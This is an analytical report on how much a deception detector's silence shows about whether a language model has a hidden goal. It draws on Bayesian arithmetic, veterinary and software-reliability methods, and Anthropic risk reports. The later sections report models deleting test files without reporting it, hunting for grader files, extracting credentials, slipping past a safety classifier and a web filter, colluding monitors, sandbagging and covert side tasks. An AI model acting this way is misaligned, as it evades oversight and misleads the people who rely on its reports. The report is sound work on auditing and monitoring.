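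Measurements of a model's awareness that it is being tested can also miss some of that awareness. Anthropic compared three methods on Mythos 5: probes, natural-language descriptions of activations, and asking the model afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three could distinguish audits from real use but agreed only weakly with one another. For audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores comparable to those for real use, while the other two methods found markedly more awareness. An auditor using only the probes would have concluded that the model took these audits for real work.

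SAE features did worse in one case from Mythos Preview's training. The model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any, and didn't mention the deletion in its final report. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10 percent of tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature that indicated awareness of one. Anthropic trusted the descriptions and treated the SAE result as a false negative, suspecting that its SAEs were too small to have learned such a feature.

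What a model writes can't replace these measurements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models it examines, the internal representation of being tested only partly matches what the models say, and the match varies by model and layer. It also traces the representation back to base models, before any training as an assistant. Asking a model whether it is being tested also suggests to the model that it is, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

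The most serious scenarios also lack a good standard of comparison, because Anthropic has plenty of ordinary coding sessions but no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes. Anthropic can't yet tell whether a model that is suspicious in a simulated emergency would be just as suspicious in a real one. If so, its suspicion doesn't make the test less representative, but if it would take the real emergency at face value, the simulation may have left the flaw dormant.

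Auditors could estimate exposure more directly by inspecting model organisms whose triggers only their makers know and counting how often the inspection activates the planted flaw. If it activated 6 of 20 flaws, exposure would be about 30 percent for triggers of that kind. But the makers would have chosen those triggers, so the estimate might not apply to triggers that arose by accident in training.

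Exposure is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because measuring it requires knowing when an unknown flaw would be active. Researchers can measure a false positive rate on clean text and sensitivity on known lies. Suppose the auditor's detector has 94 percent sensitivity, but the auditor can say only that exposure is between 10 and 90 percent. A null result then lowers a 10 percent probability of a flaw to 9.1 percent if exposure is 10 percent, or to 1.7 percent if exposure is 90 percent.

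### Raising exposure

Steering can give a feature more occasion to fire, as well as test whether it had none. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code more often during evaluations than in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code in evaluations as it would in deployment. They took the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so the method didn't need examples of the new habit.

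Hua et al. could check that steering had restored their model's deployment behavior because they already knew what that behavior was. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have a known behavior to compare against. Steering also changes the activations that a probe reads, so the auditor would have to remeasure the probe's false positive rate and sensitivity on steered models.

Making tests more realistic avoids that problem. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) re-ran real deployment tasks through its own testing software, and models couldn't reliably tell the results from the original data. Scenarios designed to test safety remained somewhat recognizable. The institute found no case of research sabotage by three Anthropic models. But realism alone wouldn't make a model confident of success, and the institute noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage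 only when it has that confidence.

Small changes to the prompt may help too. The experiments in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* indicate that evaluation awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Removing instructions that prompt the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

A developer can also run the detector on real conversations after release. The auditor then doesn't have to imitate deployment, but the detector can find the flaw only once the flaw is active with real users.

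When none of this is practical, an auditor can make a narrower claim. The free-tier inspection of the Bird Labs organism doesn't show whether the model has a hidden goal for other customers. But exposure is complete for the claim that the model isn't lying to free-tier users about such a goal. If the probe would catch those lies as often as it catches lies to enterprise users, then its not firing on a denial lowers the probability that the denial is a lie from 10 percent to 0.7 percent.

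## Do many silent readings add up to strong evidence?

Running a detector again costs very little, so an auditor with a weak detector might hope to make up for it with volume. Suppose a model with a hidden goal would lie about it every time someone asked, and the auditor asks $n$ times in different words. If the detector's errors are independent, each silence multiplies the odds by the same ratio $L$, the miss rate divided by specificity, and together they multiply the odds by

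$$LR_{\text{all silent}} = L^n$$

When $L$ is 0.27, as for the replicated deception probe, five silent readings would lower a 20 percent probability of a hidden goal to 0.04 percent, and ten would lower it to about one in two million. Ten questions are unlikely to provide such strong evidence. The result is so extreme because the calculation assumes that the readings are independent.

### The rule of three

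Statisticians make the same assumption when they estimate the rate of something that hasn't happened yet. Their usual shortcut is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If an event has probability $r$ in each trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing none is the solution of

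$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that cost a patient a limb or their life. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the rate of such injuries was still anywhere from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

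For a detector, the events to count are firings that turn out to be real. If the flaw appears in a share $r$ of transcripts and the detector catches a share $s$ of those, the limit on $r$ is $3/(ns)$. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on agent transcripts caught about 57 percent of deceptive runs. If it found nothing in 3,000 runs, the limit would be

$$\frac{3}{3000 \times 0.57} \approx 0.18\%$$

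That probe may fire on up to 4.9 percent of honest runs, so 3,000 honest runs could produce nearly 150 false alarms. "Found nothing" therefore has to mean that no firing held up when reviewers checked it. If reviewers would sometimes dismiss a real lie too, the whole procedure's sensitivity is below 57 percent and the limit is higher.

The 0.18 percent figure is an upper limit on how often the model misleads users in runs like the 3,000 sampled. It would still allow about 1,750 misleading reports in a million such runs, and it puts no limit on runs of a different kind. It is also not the probability that the model has a hidden goal. Estimating that probability requires an assumption about how often the goal would show. If the model would lie about the goal in one run in 1,000, this inspection would lower a 20 percent probability of a hidden goal to about 4 percent, but only to 19.7 percent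 if it would lie in one run in 100,000.

The rule of three also leaves out prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, rework an example in which a new contrast agent for medical imaging caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But suppose a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95 percent sure that its risk was below 0.75 percent. After the 167 patients, the doctor should be 95 percent sure that the risk is below 0.11 percent. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different limits here, from almost zero to 1.8 percent.

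Winkler and colleagues add that a cautious estimate of a test's false positive rate can lead people to take a positive result too lightly. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 negatives, in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders. Bayes' rule gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three limit as the false positive rate, and 5.3 percent when they used their best estimate. Similarly, if an auditor's detector has never fired on clean text, using the upper limit on its false positive rate would understate how strong the evidence from a firing is.

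### Misses that repeat

Independence fails because all the readings come from one detector and one model. If a probe reads a direction that has nothing to do with how this model represents its goal, it will miss the lie however the auditor words the question. Let $w$ be the probability that the detector works on this kind of flaw, and assume that otherwise it fires no more often than it would on an honest model. Then

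$$LR_{\text{all silent}} = wL^n + (1-w)$$

This has the same form as the correction for exposure. A customer tier that the auditor never tries would cause the same repeated misses. The table starts from a 20 percent probability of a hidden goal and uses $L = 0.27$.

| Silent readings | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Probability left | Odds multiplied by, if $w$ = 0.8 | Probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
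| 1 | 0.27 | 6.3% | 0.42 | 9.4% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.8% | 0.26 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0% | 0.20 | 4.8% |

The ratio can't fall below $1-w$. After five silent readings, the auditor has learned nearly everything they can from this detector. The remaining 4.8 percent comes almost entirely from the possibility that the model has a goal the detector can't pick up. In that case, another 995 questions would produce silent readings just as often as they would with an honest model. Nobody has measured $w$ for hidden goals that arose by accident. An auditor who thinks $w$ is 50 percent for such goals can at best halve the odds that the model has one.

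Real detectors work to varying degrees. At a 2 percent false positive rate, the largest probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues caught between 5 and 94 percent of each model organism's lies, with a mean of 40 percent across the eight organisms. If we assume 40 percent sensitivity on every question, ten silent readings multiply the odds of a hidden goal by 0.008. If we instead assume that a real hidden goal is equally likely to resemble any of the eight, we have to calculate the effect of ten silent readings for each organism and average the results. This gives 0.13, about 16 times as high. Nearly three-quarters of the 0.13 comes from the organism that underperforms at math, whose denials the probe hardly ever flags.

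The same thing happens whenever sensitivity varies from one kind of flaw to another, because the average of the $n$th powers of the miss rates is never smaller than the $n$th power of the average miss rate. A calculation based on the average will therefore overstate how much repetition helps. The Bird Labs organism is an extreme case. On the free tier, the probe flagged its denials no more often than honest ones, so a thousand free-tier questions would provide as little evidence as one.

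### Deciding in advance what counts as silence

More questions also give an honest model more chances to set off the detector. At a 1 percent false positive rate, an honest model has a 63 percent chance of setting it off at least once in 100 independent prompts, so an auditor who required complete silence would fail to clear nearly two-thirds of honest models. The auditor needs to decide in advance how many firings to allow across the whole inspection, because an auditor who chose the number after seeing the results could clear almost any model.

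The auditor might count four or fewer firings on 100 prompts as a null result, since an honest model produces five or more only 0.3 percent of the time. If the probe catches 37 percent of lies, a model that lied on all 100 prompts would almost never pass. But a model that lied on only five would pass 88 percent of the time, so a null result would multiply the odds that the auditor has such a model rather than an honest one by 0.88.

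A stricter threshold isn't much better in this case. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1 percent over 100 prompts, the auditor has to cut the false-alarm rate per prompt to 0.01 percent. For the bell-curve probe described earlier, this lowers sensitivity from 37 to about 4 percent, and the probe would detect at least one of the five lies about 20 percent of the time.

Reviewers can avoid this trade-off by checking every firing against other evidence, but only where such evidence exists. If a probe fires when an agent reports that it sent the right attachment, a reviewer can check the log of what it sent. No log records whether the sentence "I have no hidden goal" is true, so a reviewer can't check a firing on that sentence the same way.

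Hollinsworth and colleagues had trouble with false positives in the long episodes of one sabotage benchmark. Asking the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested was too general, so they asked whether it had worked toward "a hidden side task", which suited a test in which they had planted one. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't tailor the question this way.

### When a different detector helps more

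Once repeated silent readings have brought the ratio close to $1-w$, only a detector with different blind spots can lower it much further. The auditor in the table whose probe has been silent five times is left with a probability of 4.8 percent. Another thousand silent readings from the same probe would leave it at 4.8 percent, but one from a new detector with the same $w$ and $L$, whose failures are independent of the probe's, would lower it to 2 percent.

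With many readings from both detectors, the floor becomes the probability that both are blind to the flaw. If their blind spots are independent, the floor is 0.04, and a 20 percent probability of a flaw can fall to 1 percent. If the new detector is blind in half of the cases where the probe is, the floor is 0.10 and the probability can fall to 2.4 percent. If it is blind in all of them, it adds nothing after the probe's five silent readings.

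We can't tell from separate miss rates how often detectors miss the same lie. Two detectors that each miss 60 percent of lies could both miss anywhere from 20 to 60 percent of them, or 36 percent if their misses are independent. Researchers could settle this by publishing which detectors caught each lie. Some evidence suggests that similar detectors fail together, since several of the specialized probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained gave closely correlated scores.

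Separate catch rates are still informative when they are very high or very low. On the organism that underperforms at math, the probe caught 5 percent of the denials and the activation oracle 6 percent, so if both were tested on the same denials, at least 89 percent were missed by both. Adding the oracle would hardly strengthen a null result there. On the organism that assumes the user is female, the oracle caught 92 percent, so at most 8 percent were missed by both, and adding the oracle would make a null result far stronger. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests when no single SAE feature could. A null result from the probe would therefore add a good deal to one from a feature, but a null result from a feature would probably not add much to one from the probe.

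A monitor that reads only text has different weaknesses. When two organisms from Hollinsworth and colleagues gave matching denials of the same goal, one false and one true, the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. A text monitor cannot tell them apart, so its silent reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, as does any number of such readings combined. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* left open in 2025 whether some safety-critical states can be detected only from activations, and this looks like one of them. When an agent sabotages its task through visible actions, a text monitor could catch what a probe misses.

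Monitors can also share a failure with the model they watch. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model that FAR.AI researchers built to judge the safety of transcripts. It is accurate except when a transcript shows the model itself helping to develop bioweapons. It always calls those transcripts safe, and it recognizes them without any label saying who wrote them. Adding more copies of this monitor wouldn't help catch them. A linear probe can't collude like this, but it can extract only information that the model represents linearly, so FAR.AI recommends using both kinds of method.

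That depends on how the auditor combines the readings. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends probes as a cheap first stage that passes suspicious conversations to a more expensive monitor. This saves money and removes false alarms, but lies that the probe misses never reach the monitor. Suppose the probe catches 73 percent of lies and the monitor 60 percent, with independent errors and a 1 percent false positive rate each. If both must flag a lie to raise the alarm, they catch 44 percent, and silence multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.56, which is weaker evidence than silence from the probe alone. If either can raise the alarm, they catch 89 percent, and silence multiplies the odds by 0.11.

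### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Veterinary authorities have a similar problem when a country claims to be free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The standard method comes from Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. The analyst first chooses a design prevalence $p^*$, the smallest share of animals that would carry the infection if it were present at all. If the test has sensitivity $Se$, the chance of at least one positive among $n$ animals is

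$$1-(1-p^* Se)^n$$

If we assume that 1 percent of animals are infected (the design prevalence) and the test catches 80 percent of infections, testing 300 animals has a 91 percent chance of detecting the infection. Veterinarians follow up every positive until they confirm it or rule it out, so they treat the false positive rate of the whole survey as zero. The method also corrects for dependence between animals and between sources of data.

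Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, used ten years of negative results from foxes, raccoon dogs, pigs, wild boar and rodents to estimate the probability that Sweden was free of a fox tapeworm that can kill people. They multiplied the probabilities that testing each species would miss the parasite, as if the species were independent. Starting from even odds, they calculated a 99 percent probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at the end of 2009.

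Most of that confidence came from a few hundred foxes a year. Meat inspectors also examined 88,009 pigs over the decade, but few pigs would have been infected, and the inspectors would rarely have recognized the parasite. In any one year, the pig inspections had less than a 1 percent chance of detecting it.

The result also depended on the assumption that at least 1 percent of foxes would be infected. When Wahlström and colleagues lowered this to 0.5 percent, the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite fell to 95 percent, and at 0.05 percent it fell to 54 percent.

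The parasite turned up in Sweden in February 2011, the same month Wahlström and colleagues published their paper. Tests on 2,985 foxes then put its prevalence at about 0.1 percent (Isaksson, Hagström and colleagues, 2014, *A semi-automated magnetic capture probe based DNA extraction and real-time PCR method*). It may have arrived after 2009, but Wahlström and colleagues had warned that it might already be there below the design prevalence. At 0.1 percent, testing 300 foxes would have had only about a 21 percent chance of detecting it. A later study, *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden*, collected fox droppings near rodent-trapping sites and found the parasite in all four regions searched, including two where nobody had known whether it was present.

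*Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that EU rules on classical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, now refer to countries with a "negligible risk" rather than "free" countries, because freedom from the disease is so hard to demonstrate.

An auditor would struggle to estimate the inputs to the veterinarians' formula for a language model. Infections spread, so there is some reason to expect a minimum prevalence, but a hidden goal needn't show up in any minimum share of transcripts. Veterinarians can also measure a test's sensitivity on animals that caught the disease naturally. Isaksson and colleagues tried their new test on 93 infected foxes from Switzerland, where the parasite is common, and it detected 82 of them. It detected 96 percent of foxes with more than 100 worms and 81 percent of those with fewer. Auditors have no comparable group of models known to have developed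 hidden goals by accident. The inspection itself can't provide the missing sensitivity estimate because, as Meletis and colleagues point out, data from a place without the infection can't show how sensitive the tests are. A model might also recognize the inspection and hide its goal, which an infected fox can't do.

### Software that has never failed

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system, also have to reason from long runs without a failure. One approach is conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011 and Strigini, Littlewood, Zhao and others have since developed. An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior for the software's failure rate but may be able to defend part of one, such as 75 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using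 Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the assessor then reports the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with that belief would give.

Suppose the software has to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. The worst prior puts the remaining 25 percent right at that limit, where unacceptable software is least likely to fail during testing, and the 75 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000. If the tests are independent, 30,000 without a failure raise the assessor's confidence to about 98 percent.

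Prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing required. With test miles alone, showing that self-driving cars match human drivers takes about 275 million miles without a death (the rule of three applied to 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which prior knowledge cuts this to 69 million. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that this advantage depends on a design that justifies strong expectations of safety before testing starts.

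Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption that tests are independent. In the extreme version of their model, software that passes its first test goes on to pass all the others, even though its failure rate is too high. No number of successes can distinguish it from perfect software. If the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the software has no faults and confidence $\phi$ that its test results are positively correlated, the worst-case confidence levels off at about

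$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+\phi}$$

With $\theta$ at 80 percent and $\phi$ at 4 percent, the ceiling is 95.2 percent, the same as in the detector example, where $w$ was 0.8 and 4.8 percent doubt remained. In both cases, a fifth of the initial 20 percent doubt comes from a possibility that more testing can't rule out. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a companion paper, concludes that assuming independence can make assessments "extremely optimistic".

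They also find that when even good software should fail occasionally, confidence rises at first but falls as the run of successes grows. A very long run suggests that the tests are too easy or that whoever checks the results is missing failures.

The same can happen with a detector, since an honest model should occasionally set it off. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the detector is broken and never fires, and that otherwise it has a 1 percent false positive rate, an $L$ of 0.27 and independent errors. Ten silences multiply the odds of a hidden goal by 0.011, a hundred multiply them by 0.027, and a thousand multiply them by 0.996. After a thousand silences, the odds are almost unchanged because a broken detector is by far the most likely explanation. A few false alarms would have shown that the detector was not broken. The auditor can also test this by planting known lies among the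 prompts and checking that the detector fires on them.

Conservative Bayesian inference still has three requirements that a model audit may not meet. Test cases must occur as often as they would in real operation, someone must be able to recognize a failure, and the initial confidence must come from evidence gathered before testing. Engineers can sometimes justify that confidence by arguing that a reactor protection system is simple enough to have no faults at all. Nobody can argue that about a large language model, so much of an auditor's initial confidence would have to come from the clean records of earlier models, which are also null results.

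## How much weight do published safety arguments put on silence?

Researchers and developers already argue from null results. Some researchers hope that a null result from a single detector will one day support a numerical estimate, such as a 95 percent probability that a model has no hidden goal. In its risk reports, Anthropic relies mostly on the absence of warning signs in audits, transcripts and everyday use, with readings of the model's internals as a small supplement.

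### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors, and only the strong one relies on a detector's silence. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and when it fires, auditors know where to look. It can be useful even if it responds to misbehavior in general and not to lying in particular. Under the strong hope, the detector's silence would have to be the evidence that a model *doesn't* believe it has a certain goal, because no firing could support that claim.

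They argue for concentrating on the weak hope because auditors ultimately want to prevent harmful behavior, whatever the model believes, and because a model may have a goal without being aware of it. They argue for the strong hope because the most dangerous misalignment may require awareness. A model that carries out a sophisticated plan over many separate conversations without getting caught probably has to know what it is doing in most of them. Evidence about beliefs could also help with incidents that are hard to interpret. A model that deletes a safety log once may have made a mistake it is unlikely to repeat, but if it also believes it has a goal that the log would have exposed, we should expect it to try again.

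The case for the strong hope therefore depends on the conjecture that a model can't do serious damage without believing it has a harmful goal. If that is false, a perfect lie detector could correctly find no lie and the damage would happen anyway. Cooney and colleagues think current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, but they consider the weak hope plausible.

### From a miss rate to a 5 percent claim

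To show what the strong hope would require, they sketch a structured argument that there is less than a 5 percent probability that a model believes it has a goal to self-exfiltrate. The sketch is a diagram showing how the argument's claims, evidence and assumptions depend on each other. Nobody can observe the top claim directly, so the diagram reduces it to measurable quantities, above all the detector's miss rate.

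The measurement comes from a game in which a red team builds models, some of which lie, and a blue team tries to identify the lies without raising too many false alarms. The miss rate is the share of lies the blue team misses. If the rules make the game at least as hard as real deployment, the true miss rate should be no higher than the measured one. An auditor can then run the detector on a model and, if it flags nothing, use the measured rate to calculate how much less likely the model is to have the goal. The auditor still needs a prior, because the miss rate alone doesn't give the probability that the model has the goal.

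Cooney and colleagues discuss three gaps in this argument, which they label by their place in the diagram.

| Gap | What has to be true | How it could fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2.1 | The red team can prove that its models believe the opposite of what they say | Only lies that some method can expose get into the game | Finding out whether beliefs that one method can expose are easier for others to detect |
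| C4 | Models lie in the game as they would in deployment | A model tells easy lies during the game and saves subtle ones | Training models to evade the detector, since researchers can check whether they succeed |
| C5 | The red team applies as much pressure as frontier training does | It has less computing power, less data and less freedom in training | Letting it train against the detector or search through many more designs |

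Each failure would make the measured miss rate too low, so the errors would add up instead of canceling out. Suppose the blue team catches 90 percent of lies at a 1 percent false positive rate, and an auditor starts with a 20 percent probability that the model has the goal. If the measured rate carries over, silence lowers that to 2.5 percent. Now let $q$ be the probability that at least one of the three conditions fails, and assume that the detector is useless when that happens. Silence then multiplies the odds by

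$$0.101\,(1-q) + q$$

To bring the probability below 5 percent, this has to be less than 0.21, so $q$ can be at most 12 percent. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely to fail, the auditor has to be about 96 percent sure of each one. At 90 percent each, silence leaves a probability of 7.9 percent. Assuming that the detector is useless when any condition fails is harsh, but the example shows that a low miss rate isn't enough without strong reasons to think it carries over.

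Cooney and colleagues expect several rounds of these games, with better detectors and less uncertainty after each. They say it is unclear whether a fully satisfactory argument will ever be possible.

### Measuring what evidence does for a claim

Diagrams like this come from safety engineering, which has its own way of judging how much a piece of evidence contributes. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that evidence must both support a claim and discriminate between the claim and its alternatives, including its negation. They recommend scoring how well evidence discriminates with formulas called confirmation measures.

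*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, recommends a measure that treats a claim and its counterclaim symmetrically. A measure with this property, published by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim in 1952, scores evidence $E$ for a claim $C$ as

$$K = \frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \neg C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \neg C)}$$

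The score runs from −1, when the evidence refutes the claim, to 1, when it proves it. Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores 0. Swapping the claim and its negation only changes the sign, so an assessor can't make evidence look better by choosing which of the two to test.

The following scores are for a detector with a 2 percent false positive rate and a reader who starts out 90 percent confident that a statement is honest.

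| Sensitivity | Confidence in honesty after silence | Score of silence for "honest" | Score of firing for "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 91.4% | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 93.6% | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 94% | 99.3% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The second column shows more than 90 percent confidence in every row, but the third shows that the detector contributed almost nothing to that confidence in the first row. $K$ depends only on the likelihood ratio, so it adds no information, but its scale may be easier to use in a safety case that combines many kinds of evidence.

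The same technical notes introduce an evidential threshold. Once the evidence for a claim passes it, assessors can treat the claim as established and reason deductively from it. This makes a large safety case much easier to follow, but each accepted claim may still be false. If ten claims each have an independent 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 40 percent. An assessor who accepts "the model isn't lying" on the basis of a silent probe should therefore keep track of the remaining probability that the model is lying.

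*Assurance 2.0* also has assessors look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and build a countercase for the opposite conclusion. For a silent probe, the obvious countercase is that the model has a hidden goal the probe can't detect. Silence is just as likely under that countercase as under honesty, so it scores 0 as evidence for one over the other. To choose between them, an assessor needs evidence about the probe or about the model's ability to hide a goal.

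### Features that fired on known transgressions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports many readings of SAE features, and in most of them the feature fired. In one part of the work, Anthropic monitored the model during training using features for concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It sampled transcripts, took each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged transcripts where that activation was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where a feature had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. Staff then reviewed the most worrying clusters by hand.

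This turned up real problems. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a file system for the files used to grade its work, which it eventually found. In another transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it considered emptying them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing fired as it considered this, and the model went on to empty the files.

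We can't estimate from these examples how often the features miss a transgression. Suppose that 200 training transcripts contained a transgression and the features flagged 60 of them. Reviewers would see only those 60, so the features would appear to have caught every case even though they had missed 70 percent. Each later step could also lose real cases. For example, Claude might discard a cluster that mattered.

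Anthropic also started with known destructive or overeager actions and then looked at the features. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the necessary credentials were missing. The model searched for them and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. A feature related to security risks and data leaks fired at the first step and became more active as the search went on. In a second session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then wrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote the plan, though nothing in the text mentioned concealment.

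These cases come closer to a measurement of sensitivity, because the feature played no part in finding them. But Anthropic says only that relevant features were "often" active during such actions, and gives no percentage. It also searched a large set of features after learning what the model had done. With so many features to choose from, some with relevant labels are likely to be active on almost any transcript about credentials. An auditor who watches a few features chosen in advance has fewer chances to find a relevant one active.

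Anthropic could use both approaches to get a rough miss rate for the monitoring. Suppose its staff found 50 transgressions by reading what models did, and the monitoring had separately flagged 15 of them. The monitoring would have missed about 70 percent of that kind of transgression. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations from the share of marked fish in a second catch. This miss rate would be too low if the transgressions that people notice are also the ones that features pick up most easily, and it wouldn't cover transgressions that both methods miss.

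The system card also contains a few null readings. In the credentials case, Anthropic writes that neither the features nor its text descriptions of activations gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, although both indicated that it recognized a risk. Anthropic doesn't conclude from this that the model thought the actions were acceptable. In another case, the text descriptions showed that the model was aware of a grader but the features did not, and Anthropic trusted the descriptions and treated the features' null reading as a miss. It gives no miss rate for the features in either case, but it is appropriately cautious about interpreting their null readings.

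Even a known miss rate would need careful interpretation, because these features seem to track whether the model recognizes an action as a transgression. In Anthropic's experiments, steering with such features made a bad action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, where it seemed to make the model more aware of the problem and lead it to refuse. A careful model might therefore activate these features often, while a model that never recognized its transgressions might not activate them at all.

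In later publications, too, the researchers already had a suspicious action to examine. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which a Claude Mythos 5 agent was forbidden to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page, the agent split the address into fragments to get past the filter. Its written reasoning described this as a harmless connection test, but text decoded from its activations indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

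### How missing evidence becomes evidence of absence

Anthropic's risk reports have to reach a conclusion about the whole model, which feature firings on a few transcripts can't provide. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic builds the misalignment argument from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive (affecting behavior across many situations) is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the third claim with evidence from experience with earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, the training process, and the alignment assessment. It says each of these four makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

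A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, explains why the first claim matters so much. Anthropic defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If models can't do that, a severely misaligned one should have left traces by now. Anthropic hasn't seen such traces, so it concludes that severe misalignment is unlikely. The post sums this up as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence" and calls much of the argument "hand-wavy".

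The reasoning is valid, and it answers the countercase above. A misaligned model with strong covert capabilities would produce clean audits, clean logs and quiet detectors, just as an aligned model would. Only evidence that the model couldn't hide so well makes the countercase less probable. Let $c$ be the probability that a severely misaligned model could hide from every check. If we generously assume that the checks would catch every misaligned model that couldn't hide and never flag an aligned one, a clean record multiplies the odds of misalignment by $c$. A 20 percent prior probability of misalignment falls to 1.2 percent if $c$ is 5 percent, to 2.4 percent if it is 10 percent, and to 7 percent if it is 30 percent. More clean audits can't lower it further, and adding other kinds of evidence doesn't help much if the same ability to hide would defeat them all.

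Anthropic's April risk update on Mythos Preview contains its detailed case that covert capabilities are limited. The tests examine whether a model can do complicated reasoning without writing it down, keep a secret, and choose the right moment to act. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model has to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches it do an ordinary one. In transcripts with long written reasoning, Anthropic reports undetected success rates of about 0 percent for earlier models and 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. When a prompt told Mythos Preview to act only if it was confident, it attempted one task and succeeded undetected about 35 percent of the time. In another test, no recent Claude model could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation with an investigator who was trying to get it.

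Anthropic also tested whether models could misbehave so rarely that an audit would miss it. A model that misbehaved once in 100,000 uses would have a 97 percent chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without doing so, but would misbehave about 100 times in 10 million real ones. The researchers asked models to take a harmless action, such as naming a variable "foo", exactly 1 percent of the time. They sampled each model 4,000 times, so a model that succeeded would have taken the action about 40 times. Mythos Preview took it twice when the prompt contained a random identifier it could use, 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness, and never when it had to devise its own method.

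Zero in 4,000 is a very strong null result in one sense, because at a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of seeing no such action is less than one in a hundred quadrillion. The remaining doubt is almost entirely about whether the model was trying. Anthropic can't rule out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but considers it unlikely. In the transcripts, models often found a workable method and then second-guessed it when it called for action.

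Part of Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview wasn't sandbagging is circular. Anthropic thinks the model probably couldn't have planned such well-judged underperformance without some related reasoning appearing in the transcripts, but the tests are partly meant to establish whether a model can plan without leaving readable reasoning. Anthropic also argues that scores on the secret side tasks changed plausibly from one model generation to the next, and that a version of the model trained to refuse less did no better on SHADE-Arena. It acknowledges a limitation that weakens its case. The prompts contained the secret information, which may have made that information harder to hide than a goal acquired in training.

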